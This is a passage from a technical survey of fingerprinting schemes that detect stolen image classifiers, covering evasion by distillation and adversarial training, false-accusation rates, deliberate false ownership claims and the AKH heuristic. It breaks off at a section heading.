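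Lukas and colleagues then discard every perturbation that scores below 0.95. If the score counts final answers, a perturbation passes only if it works on all 18 copies and none of the 18 independent models, because a single exception lowers the score to 17/18, or 0.944. A score based on average probabilities is slightly less strict.

### How well it worked

Lukas and colleagues tested the fingerprint on ten new copies, trained on the source model's labels, and ten new independent models. The AUC was 1.0, compared with 0.63 for IPGuard. A perfect score on only twenty models is limited evidence, however.

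IPGuard's poor result is unsurprising, since Cao and colleagues themselves named distillation as a possible way to evade it. A network trained from scratch, even on the source model's labels, is unlikely to match the source model's predictions of the implausible classes that IPGuard tends to use.

Copies with ResNet, DenseNet and VGG architectures all kept the conferrable fingerprint, even though every network in the ensemble was a ResNet20. Training on the source model's labels can therefore pass a fingerprint to an architecture that the owner never tried. The fingerprint also survived fine-tuning, pruning and three extraction methods from earlier research.

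The size of the perturbation made a large difference. These are the average matching rates at the smallest and largest sizes, measured as the largest change to any pixel:

| Perturbation size | Copies | Independent models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 85% | 42% | 43 points |
| 0.15 | 98% | 75% | 23 points |

The larger perturbations raised the copies' matching rate by 13 percentage points and the independent models' rate by 33. The score computed from these averages falls from 0.49 to 0.25.

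The linear example suggests why, since only steps within a certain range of lengths fooled the copy but not the independent model. That range is probably narrower for an extracted copy than for a pruned one, because an extracted copy's boundary matches the source model's only where training on the labels made it match. Within that range, a perturbation can exploit a mistake that only the source model and its copies make. A perturbation of 0.15 is large enough to add features that nearly every network associates with the wrong class, which would fool the independent models too.

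Even at 0.01, new independent models gave the recorded answer 42% of the time, although the search and filter were designed to prevent this. The search probably kept the 18 independent models in the ensemble from giving that answer partly by exploiting peculiarities of those networks. More models, or more varied ones, might have lowered the rate. Lukas and colleagues used thresholds from 63% to 87%, which lie about halfway between the two averages at each end of the table.

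### Two ways to lose the fingerprint

When an attacker trained a copy from scratch with adversarial training, the copy matched only 15% of the fingerprint, little more than random guessing would. A typical independent model matched more than that, and no threshold in the range that Lukas and colleagues used would have identified the model as a copy.

Guan and colleagues describe a version of this attack for a thief who has no true labels. The thief first extracts a copy in the usual way, then trains it for a few more passes on the following problem:

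minimise over the copy's weights: sum over images of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f_copy(x + δ), f_source(x)) ]

This is ordinary adversarial training, except that the source model's output on the *unperturbed* image replaces the true label. The copy still makes the source model's mistakes on ordinary photographs, but no longer makes those recorded in the fingerprint.

In Guan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the extra step lowered the accuracy of extracted copies only slightly, by 2.5 to 3.8 percentage points depending on the architecture. For example, a VGG copy fell from 86.2% to 83.6%, while the source model scored 87.3%.

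Transfer learning, which reuses what a network learned on one task when training it for another, also removed the fingerprint if the thief had the owner's data, but the fingerprint survived if the thief had none of it. This fits the account of inherited mistakes, since the source model makes few mistakes on its own training images and so has few to pass on. A thief with all of the owner's labelled data has less reason to steal the model, so this failure may matter less in practice than the one under adversarial training.

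### A later replication

Guan and colleagues rebuilt the conferrable fingerprint and tested it under harder conditions. They trained copies and independent models with four architectures (VGG, ResNet, DenseNet and MobileNet), five networks of each. On CIFAR-10, the fingerprint's AUC fell to 0.83 for copies trained on labels and 0.90 for copies trained on probabilities. IPGuard scored 0.81 on both, so the conferrable fingerprint's lead over IPGuard shrank from 0.37 in the original paper to 0.02 for copies trained on labels.

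Guan, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Sample Correlation for Fingerprinting Deep Face Recognition*, repeat these figures and add a test on KDEF, a set of photographs of facial expressions. They also report F1 scores, which measure how well a fingerprint does at one fixed threshold:

F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + missed + falsely accused)

They set the threshold at the highest matching rate among four independent models. With 20 copies of each kind and 20 independent models, the published F1 scores allow us to work out how many models crossed it. For label-trained copies on CIFAR-10, for instance, the F1 of 0.36 fits 5 copies caught, 15 missed and 3 independent models falsely accused, since 10/(10 + 15 + 3) is 0.36. The same three false accusations also fit the other CIFAR-10 scores. The table gives each AUC with the reconstructed number of copies caught:

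| Data | Copies trained on labels | Copies trained on probabilities | Adversarially trained copies | Independent models accused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.83 (5 of 20) | 0.90 (7 of 20) | 0.52 (1 of 20) | 3 of 20 |
| KDEF | 0.77 (10 of 20) | 0.82 (13 of 20) | 0.58 (2 of 20) | 4 of 20 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1.00 (20 of 20) | 1.00 (20 of 20) | 0.78 (12 of 20) | 3 of 20 |

With this threshold, the owner would miss three quarters of the copies and wrongly accuse three developers, even though the AUC was 0.83. On Tiny-ImageNet, the AUC was 1.00 to two decimal places, so some threshold would have separated copies from other models almost perfectly. But four examples were too few to find that threshold, and the owner wrongly identified three models as copies.

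Guan and colleagues attribute the low AUCs to architecture. Some architectures resist perturbations better than others, so a copy with a resistant architecture can match less often than an independent model with a vulnerable one. The owner would not discover this from an ensemble made up entirely of ResNet20s. The original fingerprint had high matching rates on VGG and DenseNet copies, but those rates also have to exceed the rates of independent models from every architecture.

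Guan and colleagues tested the conferrable fingerprint as a rival to their own scheme, so their replication is not neutral. Their scheme compares a model's responses to pairs of ordinary or lightly edited photographs, and it had an AUC of 1.00 on extracted CIFAR-10 copies. A different perturbation size or a smaller ensemble could also have weakened the rebuilt fingerprint. But its near-failure on adversarially trained copies agrees with Lukas and colleagues' own results.

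The 2024 experiments also covered face verification, in which a model decides whether two photographs show the same person. The conferrable fingerprint, adapted to this task, scored 0.99 on distilled copies, compared with 0.70 for IPGuard. It scored 0.00 on copies that started from the source model's weights and were then adversarially trained, which means every independent model matched the fingerprint better than every copy did.

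### Distillation in the 2026 comparison

Yang and colleagues tested seven schemes on distilled copies, but the conferrable fingerprint was not among them. They also tried a combined attack, in which the thief prunes the stolen model and then distils the pruned version into a new network. These are the AUCs on CIFAR-10:

| Scheme | Distillation | Pruning, then distillation |
|---|---|---|
| AnaFP | 0.756 | 0.689 |
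| Universal perturbation | 0.679 | 0.625 |
| ADV-TRA | 0.660 | 0.633 |
| AKH | 0.616 | 0.636 |
| GMFIP | 0.591 | 0.601 |
| IPGuard | 0.559 | 0.596 |
| MarginFinger | 0.554 | 0.543 |

AnaFP performed best under both attacks, but a threshold that flagged 80% of the distilled copies also flagged 22% of the independent models. At those rates, an owner testing 20 copies and 120 independent models would identify 16 copies and wrongly accuse the developers of about 26 independent models.

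Pruning first probably hurts AnaFP because the new network learns the pruned model's mistakes, and some of those differ from the source model's. AUC rose for three schemes, but the increases were small compared with the variation between runs, so they are not evidence against this explanation. For instance, IPGuard's AUC for distilled copies had a standard deviation of 0.105.

On CIFAR-100, the universal perturbation had the best AUC for distillation, at 0.598, and AKH had the best for pruning followed by distillation, at 0.601. Both scores are not far above chance and less than 0.03 higher than AnaFP's. AnaFP did somewhat better on handwritten digits, where it scored 0.792 and 0.788.

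AnaFP's low score is more informative because its reference copies included distilled ones. Starting from high-margin images may have lowered the score, because the source model makes no mistakes on them for a copy to learn.

### Why the results differ so much

The studies disagree even about the same scheme on the same dataset. Peng and colleagues reported an AUC of 1.0 for their universal perturbation on CIFAR-10, while Yang and colleagues measured 0.679 on distilled copies. IPGuard appears in four sets of tests on extracted CIFAR-10 copies:

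| Tests by | IPGuard's AUC |
|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 0.559 |
| Lukas and colleagues | 0.63 |
| Peng and colleagues | 0.75 |
| Guan and colleagues | 0.81 |

Test conditions can evidently change the AUC by 0.25, more than the difference between most schemes, so the conferrable fingerprint's AUC of 1.0 does not show that it is better than AnaFP, which scored 0.756. Judging by IPGuard's scores, though, Lukas and colleagues did not simply use an easy test.

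The thief's choice of images may explain part of the disagreement. In Guan and colleagues' experiments, the thief labelled images that the source model had never seen. On Tiny-ImageNet, the source model had only 250 training images per class, and its accuracy would have been about 40% without a reduction in the number of classes. Even with fewer classes, it probably made many mistakes for a copy to inherit. The conferrable fingerprint separated copies from independent models almost perfectly on this dataset. Yang and colleagues trained their source model for 600 passes and distilled it at a temperature of 1. If they distilled it on the same training images, its outputs would have been close to the true labels. That would explain why even CIFAR-100, a hard task with 100 classes, gave AUCs of about 0.6.

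Yang and Lai's NaturalFinger also performed well, with a matching-rate lead of nearly 100 percentage points on some distilled copies, including copies with architectures that its reference models did not use, such as Xception. But their source and independent models were trained on separate data, which may again have made false matches less likely.

A small experiment could settle this. It would extract two groups of copies from one source model, one using the model's own training images and the other using new images, and compare both groups with the same independent models. If the account of inherited mistakes is right, every fingerprinting scheme should do better on the copies made with new images.

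### What the ensemble costs

The owner has to train 36 extra networks to make a conferrable fingerprint. Peng and colleagues point out that the search must also compute gradients through the ensemble, so each step is slower than in an ordinary attack. Guan and colleagues measured 25,537 seconds, or about seven hours, for the whole process, compared with less than eight minutes for IPGuard.

Seven hours is practical for a small CIFAR-10 classifier, and the owner has to spend them only once per model. For a model that takes weeks to train, 36 more training runs would be impractical. Using smaller networks in the ensemble might work, since the fingerprint survives across architectures. Yang and colleagues suggest downloading public models as independent references, which would remove up to half of the training. The copies are harder to replace because each has to learn from the source model's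 outputs.

AnaFP's published time for a ResNet-18, using four reference models, is 33 minutes. This includes selecting images, running the attack and searching for a distance, but not training the reference models, so it is not directly comparable.

Yang and colleagues trained each distilled CIFAR-10 copy for 600 passes through the data, as many as the source model. A thief who does this avoids the cost of labelling data but saves hardly any computing time. Cao and colleagues expect the contest between owners and thieves to last until stealing a model and evading its fingerprint costs more than training a model from scratch. Distillation may already be close to that point for small image classifiers. It remains attractive when labelling is the main expense or the thief can't get the source model's training data.

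## How often does a fingerprint match an innocent model?

Published rates of false accusation run from zero to about 40%, depending on the scheme and on which innocent models the researchers try. Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *FIT-Print*, started from four classifiers of flowers and dog breeds and made twelve copies of each. They then checked each classifier's fingerprint against the 36 copies of the other three, which gives 144 comparisons where any match is false:

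| Scheme | False matches |
|---|---|
| SAC | 39.6% |
| IPGuard | 30.6% |
| Zest | 7.6% |
| MetaV | 4.8% |
| ModelDiff | 4.0% |
| FIT-Print | 0% |

Like ModelDiff and Zest, Guan and colleagues' SAC compares patterns in a model's outputs instead of individual wrong answers. FIT-Print is Shao and colleagues' own scheme.

### Why matches are more common than chance

One might expect an innocent model to match one input in c, where c is the number of classes. But a match requires the model to be fooled and then to pick the recorded class, so the expected matching rate is

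(share of inputs that fool the model) × (share of those mistakes that hit the recorded class)

Suppose a fingerprint consists of 100 perturbed cat images that the source model classifies as "dog", and 60 of them fool an independent model. Cats look more like dogs than like lorries, so the independent model might classify perhaps 42 of those 60 as "dog", compared with about 7 if its mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. If none of the images fool a model, it matches on none of them, so the matching rate can also be well below 1/c.

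An innocent model can match a fingerprint far more often than chance. Random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would match 0.1% of inputs, but VGG-19 matched 16% of even the most selective inputs that Wang and colleagues made on VGG-16.

*False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the fingerprint of Lukas and colleagues and tested it on CIFAR-10. The innocent model that matched best did so on 28% of inputs, nearly three times the chance rate. Lukas and colleagues themselves had measured higher rates, with averages of 42% and more.

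Similar training data alone can cause a false match. In Liu and colleagues' tests, dataset inference, a scheme that checks whether a suspect treats the owner's training images differently from other images, gave an innocent CIFAR-10 model a score of 90%, while the lowest score among actual copies was 72.8%. The scheme shares this difficulty with fingerprints that, unlike it, rely on perturbations that cross a boundary.

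### What a test with no false matches proves

If a fingerprint falsely matches a share p of all innocent models, the chance of seeing no false match among n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still give a clean result at least 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95% upper bound on the false-accusation rate:

| Innocent models tested, with no match | Upper bound on the true rate |
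|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 80 | 3.7% |
| 120 | 2.5% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Lukas and colleagues tested their fingerprint on ten new independent models. Even if none of the ten matched, the fingerprint could still falsely match up to about one innocent model in four, at 95% confidence. Cao and colleagues used 80 models for IPGuard, and Yang and colleagues used 120 for AnaFP. When none of n models matches, this upper limit is roughly 3/n.

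A few false matches widen the uncertainty further. When Guan and colleagues rebuilt the conferrable fingerprint for CIFAR-10, it falsely matched 3 of 20 independent models at their threshold. The observed rate is 15%, but the true rate could be as high as 34%. Six false matches among 120 models give a false positive rate of 5%, with an upper bound of nearly 10%. If researchers set the threshold on the same models they use to report the rate, even the upper bound is optimistic.

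These differences matter because an owner who searches the market will test many more innocent models than copies. Suppose the owner checks 200 services, 10 of which run copies, and the fingerprint matches 9 of the copies. With a false-accusation rate of 2.5%, the owner also accuses about 5 of the 190 innocent services, so roughly one accusation in three is wrong. With a rate of 26%, the owner accuses about 49 innocent services, and more than four accusations in five are wrong.

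The bounds also assume that the tested models are a random sample of the models an owner will encounter, which isn't true of any published test set. Researchers usually train their own independent models from a handful of architectures, and these may not resemble the models of the owner's closest competitors. Yang and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with the reference models they use to design a fingerprint. They say the resulting error depends on the choice of models and can't be derived theoretically.

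Models within a test set can also be too similar to count separately. The 120 independent models in the AnaFP experiments come from ten architectures. If models with the same architecture nearly always matched or failed together, the test would effectively contain ten observations, and the upper bound on the false-match rate when no model matches would rise from 2.5% to 26%. The correct bound is probably somewhere in between.

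FIT-Print's false-match rate of 0% has the same weakness, because its 144 trials may not be independent. If they are, the upper bound on the true rate is 2.1%. But the innocent models are all copies of four originals, and there are only 12 ways to pair one original's fingerprint with another original's copies. If copies of the same original behave alike, the upper bound is 22%.

### Models with the same public ancestor

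Suppose two companies download the same public network and fine-tune it for the same task. Both models inherit most of their behaviour from the same weights, so a fingerprint made from one may match the other, even though neither company copied the other's model.

In the linear example, suppose the owner and an innocent company each start from the same public weights and add a random vector that is a third as long as those weights and at right angles to them. If the two added vectors are also at right angles to each other, the cosine between the two companies' weights is 0.9. The innocent company's model changes its answer once the step is longer than 1.11, compared with 1.05 for a thief's copy and 2 for a separately trained model. An owner who chose a step of 1.5 after testing only unrelated models would therefore accuse the innocent company too.

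Chen, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning*, provide direct evidence that models with a shared ancestor keep recognisable behaviour. They call the public network the teacher and the models built on it students. To build a test for one teacher, they took an ordinary photograph x and searched for another image x′ that produces almost the same features in the teacher's encoder e:

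minimise ‖e(x′) − e(x)‖

The second image often looks like coloured noise to a person. But if a student uses that encoder, its final layers receive nearly the same features from both images, so it should give both the same label. The test counts how often the two labels match. Which labels the student gives doesn't matter, so the same pairs of images work on students with entirely different tasks.

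Chen and colleagues built 126 students from seven public teachers, three per teacher for each of six tasks, which included handwritten digits, facial attributes and CIFAR-100. With 100 pairs of images per teacher, the test traced every student to its teacher, and 50 pairs were also enough. One set of images therefore identified all 18 students of a teacher, although no student was a copy of another.

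In these experiments the students kept the teacher's encoder frozen. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned more of the encoder, identification generally became less accurate. The right teacher stood out much less for ResNet-18, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet-121, perhaps because fine-tuning also changes the statistics stored in their batch-normalisation layers. So two companies' models are most likely to be mistaken for copies of each other if both companies replace only the final layers of the same teacher. Long fine-tuning on different data should reduce that risk.

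Chen and colleagues did not measure the false-accusation rate directly by making a fingerprint on one student and testing it on another. Their images are also designed to reveal the teacher, whereas an owner's fingerprint is meant to identify one student. A scheme that uses independent models to select inputs might filter out the teacher's behaviour, but only if some of those models have the same teacher. An owner whose model began as a public network should therefore include other models fine-tuned from that network in the tests. Without them, a match could equally mean that the competitor took the owner's model or that both companies started from the same public network.

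For the public network's developer, however, a match is correct evidence of reuse, because every student derives from their model. Whether the reuse was wrongful depends on the licence.

The teacher test also produced accidental matches. It should have returned "no answer" for 18 students of GoogLeNet, which was not on the list of candidates, but it matched 5 of them to a wrong teacher. It also matched 5 of 36 models to a teacher when Chen and colleagues had trained them from scratch, without one.

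False matches were far more common on tasks with few classes. When Chen and colleagues tested VGG-19's images on classifiers built on VGG-16, 66% to 86% of pairs matched for cat-or-dog classifiers, but only 4% to 13% for CIFAR-100 classifiers. With two classes, two unrelated images get the same label half the time by chance. The rate can be higher if the model puts most unrecognisable images in one class. A model that labelled every image "cat" would match every teacher perfectly. For this reason, Chen and colleagues also check how varied the matching labels are, and treat a match as weak evidence if the model gave nearly all the images the same label.

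### False claims made on purpose

The discussion so far assumes an honest owner. A dishonest owner could deliberately choose inputs that transfer to independent models, which is the opposite of what Lukas and colleagues intended.

Liu and colleagues studied this in a setting with an accuser, a suspect and a judge. The accuser first registers a cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes the model, the inputs and the recorded answers without revealing them. The commitment is dated, and the judge rejects a claim if the suspect registered first. A dishonest accuser therefore has to prepare the inputs before the victim's model exists, without knowing its architecture or weights. High transfer makes this possible, because inputs that fool nearly every model for a task in the same way will probably fool future models too.

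The outcome depends on the judge's threshold. Liu and colleagues consider three:

- A lenient threshold equals the highest matching rate among innocent models that the judge has trained.
- A strict threshold equals the lowest matching rate among copies that the judge has made.
- A mixed threshold is the average of the two groups, and Liu and colleagues consider it the most sensible.

These are the results for the fingerprint of Lukas and colleagues when the accuser's and the victim's models had different architectures and different training data:

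| Victim's model | Lenient threshold | Mixed threshold | Strict threshold | Match under a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 28% | 57.5% | 87% | 94.3% |
| Classifier for ten ImageNet classes | 14% | 30% | 46% | 72.6% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 21% | 28.5% | 36% | 68.4% |

Amazon Rekognition is a commercial service that can detect facial features. Liu and colleagues did not know its architecture or training data, and used their own model, trained on public photographs of celebrities. Each question had only two possible answers, so any input that fooled the service also counted as a match. The 68.4% match rate is therefore less impressive than it would be with ten classes, but it still passes every threshold.

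The accuser's model can be less accurate than the victim's. In another CIFAR-10 experiment, a model with 75% accuracy was enough for the accuser to pass the mixed thresholds against a victim model with 86.3% accuracy.

False claims passed the mixed threshold for all six schemes that Liu and colleagues tested: the conferrable fingerprint, dataset inference and four watermarks. They write that only one watermark, labelled Li (b), resisted false claims at the strict threshold, but their figures show that DAWN, a watermark that alters some of a model's answers to its users, also did so in the hardest CIFAR-10 case, with a match of 69.3% against a threshold of 76%. Li (b) resisted them only on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where the threshold was a perfect match.

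They surveyed ten more schemes, including IPGuard and MetaV, but did not test them. They argue that the same approach applies because all ten schemes check a suspect model's outputs on inputs that the accuser supplies. The attack also assumes that the accuser has data similar to the victim's, so a model trained on rare or private data may be harder to claim.

ModelDiff, Zest and SAC need a different trick, because they compare output patterns instead of recording mistakes. Shao and colleagues made unusually easy images, which every competent model classifies correctly and with high confidence. The outputs of unrelated models then look alike. These are the average distances between the source model's outputs and those of other models for the dog breeds, where a smaller distance suggests a copy:

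| Scheme | Innocent models, honest images | Innocent models, false claim | Real copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDiff | 0.131 | 0.093 | 0.108 |
| Zest | 0.177 | 0.114 | 0.095 |
| SAC | 0.080 | 0.078 | 0.079 |

The attack clearly worked on ModelDiff, where innocent models ended up closer to the source than real copies. Shao and colleagues count Zest as broken too, though its innocent models were still 20% further from the source than the average copy, and a careful threshold might have correctly classified some of them as innocent. SAC barely separated innocent models from copies before the attack.

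### FIT-Print's targeted fingerprints

Shao and colleagues argue that false claims arise because owners can register whatever answers their inputs happen to produce. In FIT-Print, the owner must first choose a target pattern, such as a company logo shrunk to 16 by 16 black and white squares (256 bits). The owner then perturbs a set of images until the source model's outputs encode the pattern, and registers the model, the images and the pattern.

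In one version, FIT-ModelDiff, each bit comes from a pair of images, an original x and its perturbed version x + r. The verifier measures the cosine similarity between the model's outputs for the two. The bit is +1 if

cos_sim(f(x + r), f(x)) ≥ cos(π/8) ≈ 0.92

and −1 otherwise. The owner therefore adjusts some perturbations to change the output a lot and others to leave it nearly the same. The other version, FIT-LIME, hides parts of an image and works out from the model's uncertainty how much each of 256 tiles matters.

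The verifier extracts the bits from a suspect and counts how many differ from the target. If an innocent model's bits were fair coin tosses, the chance that at most a share τ of the k bits would differ is

sum over d from 0 to ⌊τk⌋ of C(k, d) · (1/2)^k

where C(k, d) is the number of ways to choose d wrong bits out of k. Shao and colleagues wanted this to be below one in a billion, which gives τ = 0.316 for 256 bits. A suspect can get up to 80 bits wrong and still count as a copy.

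FIT-Print recognised all 48 copies tested, including extracted ones and those adapted to new tasks. None had more than 22.7% of its bits wrong. In a further test, a dishonest owner also optimised the images on independent models so that the pattern would transfer. The innocent models' error rates barely changed and stayed above the threshold.

The real false-accusation rate differs from one in a billion because bits from an innocent model do not behave like coin tosses. In FIT-ModelDiff, a model that hardly reacts to the perturbations gives +1 for every bit. Its error rate equals the share of −1s in the target pattern, so a pattern with more than about 68% of its bits at +1 would match any such model. The three patterns that Shao and colleagues tried caused no false matches, but a registry would have to require patterns that balance +1s and −1s.

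When the verifier sees only the suspect model's top answer, not its scores, innocent models get an average of 36.9% of bits wrong with FIT-ModelDiff. Random bits would have an error rate that low less than once in 10,000 attempts. No innocent model crossed the threshold in that test either, but the average was only about five percentage points from it.

Shao and colleagues also argue that targeted perturbations transfer less than untargeted ones. This is true, but it may not be enough to prevent false matches. Two of the watermarks that Liu and colleagues attacked required specific wrong classes, and false claims on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet still matched 69% to 100% of the time. FIT-Print requires much more than a wrong class, so it is probably harder to abuse, but Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal proof, and only they have attacked it so far.

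### Registration and neutral checks

A dated registration prevents an accuser from tailoring inputs to a model that already exists, and shows which of two rival claims came first. Liu and colleagues' experiments show that it doesn't stop an accuser from using inputs that transfer widely. It also needs a trusted registry. Shao and colleagues say that none exists yet, though they expect patent offices or AI regulators to run one. Without a registry, an accuser can query the victim's model and craft inputs that fool only that model.

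A judge could also run the accuser's inputs on a private pool of independent models. Inputs that transfer widely would match those models too and expose the accuser. Liu and colleagues suggest rejecting a claim if all the models in the pool match, which seems too lenient, since inputs that match nine innocent models out of ten would pass. Rejecting a claim after a single match is stricter, but how well it works depends on the size of the pool. With ten models, inputs that match a quarter of all innocent models would still pass about one time in 18. The pool also has to contain models like the suspect's. If the suspect's model is a student of a public network, the pool should include other students of that network. An accuser who can bring many claims could gradually learn which inputs the pool doesn't match, so Liu and colleagues recommend limiting disputes or charging for them.

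Instead, the owner could register only the model, and the judge could generate the fingerprint if a dispute arose. Honest owners would then not have to make fingerprints they never use. This works for schemes that derive their inputs from a finished model, and it removes the accuser's main opportunity to cheat. But the owner must hand over the model, and the judge must provide any reference models the scheme requires. Another option is a cryptographic proof that the accuser followed the correct procedure. To be secure, the proof would have to cover the training of the source model, which Liu and colleagues think would take far too much computation.

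Innocent developers can protect themselves with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, it cut the match under a false claim from 94.3% to 32.5%, which is below the mixed threshold for the conferrable fingerprint but above the lenient one. However, it also lowered the model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%, and Liu and colleagues say training takes 3 to 30 times as long as usual. An accuser could respond with larger perturbations, although a judge might notice those.

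## Do perturbed images work better than images the model already gets wrong?

A source model also makes mistakes on ordinary photographs, and its copies may repeat them. Godinot and colleagues built a fingerprint from only these mistakes, and it did about as well as the best of four more complicated schemes. They call it the Anna Karenina Heuristic (AKH), after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike while unhappy ones differ, because accurate models share their right answers but tend to make different mistakes.

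To use AKH, the owner runs the source model on labelled images, such as its test set, and keeps the ones it gets wrong. The owner then sends these to the suspect model and counts how often it gives the same wrong answer. This requires no gradients or attack. Yang and colleagues took 20 seconds to make an AKH fingerprint for a ResNet-18, compared with 33 minutes for AnaFP and almost five hours for the universal perturbation.

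### Queries, representation and detection

Godinot and colleagues describe every fingerprinting scheme as a combination of three choices, which they abbreviate to QuRD:

- The *queries* are the images that the owner sends.
- The *representation* is what the owner computes from the answers. It can be the answers themselves, the distance between the outputs for two paired images, or the distances between the outputs for all the images.
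- *Detection* is the rule for comparing the suspect's representation with the source model's. It can be a distance with a threshold or a trained classifier.

Some of the schemes from earlier sections break down like this:

| Scheme | Queries | Representation | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPGuard | Perturbed images | Answers | Threshold |
| ModelDiff | Images and their perturbed versions | Distance within each pair | Threshold |
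| SAC | Misclassified or edited images | Distances between all images | Threshold |
| MetaV | Optimised noisy images | Outputs | Trained classifier |
| AKH | Misclassified images | Answers | Threshold |

IPGuard and AKH differ only in their queries, so comparing them is a fairly clean test of whether perturbing images helps.

### A guarantee for AKH

AKH has a mathematical bound on how often it clears a different model, which Godinot and colleagues say no earlier fingerprint had. Suppose the owner sends the suspect one image, chosen at random from the source model's mistakes, and accuses the suspect if it gives the same wrong answer. An exact copy always gives that answer, so the test never misses one.

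For any other model, let α be the source model's accuracy, α′ the other model's accuracy, and δ the share of ordinary images on which the two disagree. Where the source model is right, they can disagree only if the other model is wrong, which happens on at most 1 − α′ of all images. The remaining disagreements must fall on the source model's mistakes:

P(disagree and source wrong) ≥ δ − (1 − α′)

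P(disagree, given source wrong) ≥ (δ − (1 − α′)) / (1 − α)

The second line follows because the source model gets a fraction 1 − α of images wrong. The left side is the probability that AKH does not flag the other model.

If both models have an accuracy of 0.9 and disagree on 15% of images, the bound is (0.15 − 0.1)/0.1, or 0.5. A randomly chosen photograph would distinguish the two models only 15% of the time.

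The published bound can be tightened. Out of 1,000 images, these two models disagree on 150 and each gets 100 wrong. Since they are equally accurate, the number of images that only the source model gets right equals the number that only the other model gets right, so each group has at most 75 images. At least 75 of the 150 disagreements are therefore among the source model's 100 mistakes, and AKH clears the other model at least 75% of the time. In general, this argument gives a bound of (δ + α′ − α) / (2(1 − α)), which is never lower than the published one.

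The difference matters when the owner sends several images and takes a majority vote, as Godinot and colleagues suggest. Voting doesn't help if each image clears an innocent model with probability 0.5, but if the probability is 0.75, a vote over 11 images wrongly flags the model only about 3% of the time.

Neither bound predicts how well AKH will work on real copies. A pruned or extracted copy also disagrees with the source model on some images, so it counts as a different model under the same formula, which helps make it look independent. The bounds also weaken when models agree more. If both models are 95% accurate and disagree on 5% of images, the published bound falls to zero and the tighter one to 0.5. AKH works only if copies repeat more of the source model's mistakes than independent models do, which has to be measured.

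### Results with 100 queries

Godinot and colleagues tested AKH on two existing collections of models. ModelReuse contains classifiers of flowers and dog breeds, and SACBench contains the CIFAR-10 models that Guan and colleagues made to test SAC. Every scheme could send 100 images. These are the TPRs at 5% FPR, where a detector that guessed blindly would score 0.05:

| Type of copy | IPGuard | ModelDiff | Zest | SAC | AKH | Random images |
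|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantized | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Fine-tuned | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Adapted by transfer learning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Pruned | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Trained on probabilities | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Trained on labels | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.07 |
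| Trained on labels, with adversarial training | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.06 |

For every 100 copies of each kind, AKH missed three more pruned copies than IPGuard, but caught 34 more of the copies trained on labels and 90 more of those with adversarial training. SAC, which also queries with misclassified images, did even better on extracted copies, but it needs the suspect's class probabilities, while AKH needs only the top answer.

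AKH still missed more than half of the copies trained on labels, so it is far from solving extraction. Schemes can be compared within a row, but comparing rows can mislead because they cover different models. The rate is 0.92 for adversarially trained copies and 0.46 in the row above, but this doesn't show that adversarial training makes copies easier to catch. Only SACBench includes adversarially trained copies, while the row above also includes ModelReuse, where copies and independent models are harder to tell apart.

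Most schemes improved little beyond 50 to 100 queries, probably because of sampling error. If an independent model repeats 35% of the source model's mistakes, its matching rate over 100 images will typically be off by about five percentage points. Sending 400 images halves that error but doesn't change how much the models differ. ModelDiff and SAC got worse between 100 and 400 queries. Zest was at a disadvantage with only 100, since its published version uses 1,000 to 128,000.

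### Why ordinary mistakes outlast perturbations

A thief who extracts a model wants the copy to give the same answers as the source model on ordinary photographs. An AKH fingerprint is made of ordinary photographs, so the copy learns the source model's answers to them through the same training that makes it useful.

Labels on ordinary photographs give much less information about how the source model classifies perturbed images, so a copy trained from new starting weights can match all those labels and still classify a perturbed image differently.

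Adversarial training on the source model's labels widens this gap because it removes the mistakes that IPGuard records but not the mistakes on unperturbed images. If the source model labels a picture of a white cat as a dog, the copy learns to label every slightly altered version of that picture as a dog too, so the training may make this mistake more stable.

Ordinary images should also be harder for a thief to disrupt. Compressing each incoming image as a JPEG or reducing its number of colours could weaken a perturbation, but should affect an unperturbed photograph much less. Neither collection of test models includes such a defence.

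AKH is weak against a thief who has true labels and can use them to correct the source model's mistakes. These corrections also improve the stolen model, whereas adversarial training usually lowers its accuracy. Independent models may also share the mistakes. A photograph may be ambiguous, or its label in the test set may be wrong, in which case every good model will "misclassify" it in the same way. An owner should at least discard images that several independent models get wrong in the same way.

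### Benchmarks that are too easy

Godinot and colleagues conclude that the main problem is how researchers test fingerprints. Every published scheme in their comparison caught all the quantized and fine-tuned copies, and all but Zest caught every copy adapted by transfer learning. Even 100 random photographs were enough to catch every fine-tuned copy. Including such copies in a test raises every scheme's average but doesn't help researchers tell which scheme is better.

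They also argue that recognising a modified copy and recognising an extracted one are different problems, and that a single average hides this difference. Extraction also takes a thief much more work than pruning a stolen model, because it means training a whole model.

They also criticize the pairs of models in SACBench. For each pair, they measured how often the second model disagreed with the source model on the source model's mistakes. In SACBench, copies and independent models had clearly different rates, with little variation within each group. In ModelReuse, the two groups overlapped heavily. SACBench therefore suits any scheme that uses misclassified images, including SAC, which Guan and colleagues introduced with it.

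This criticism also weakens the case for AKH, because its most impressive result, 0.92 on adversarially trained copies, comes entirely from SACBench. Its advantage on copies trained on labels is better supported, because those results include ModelReuse.

### The 2026 evaluations

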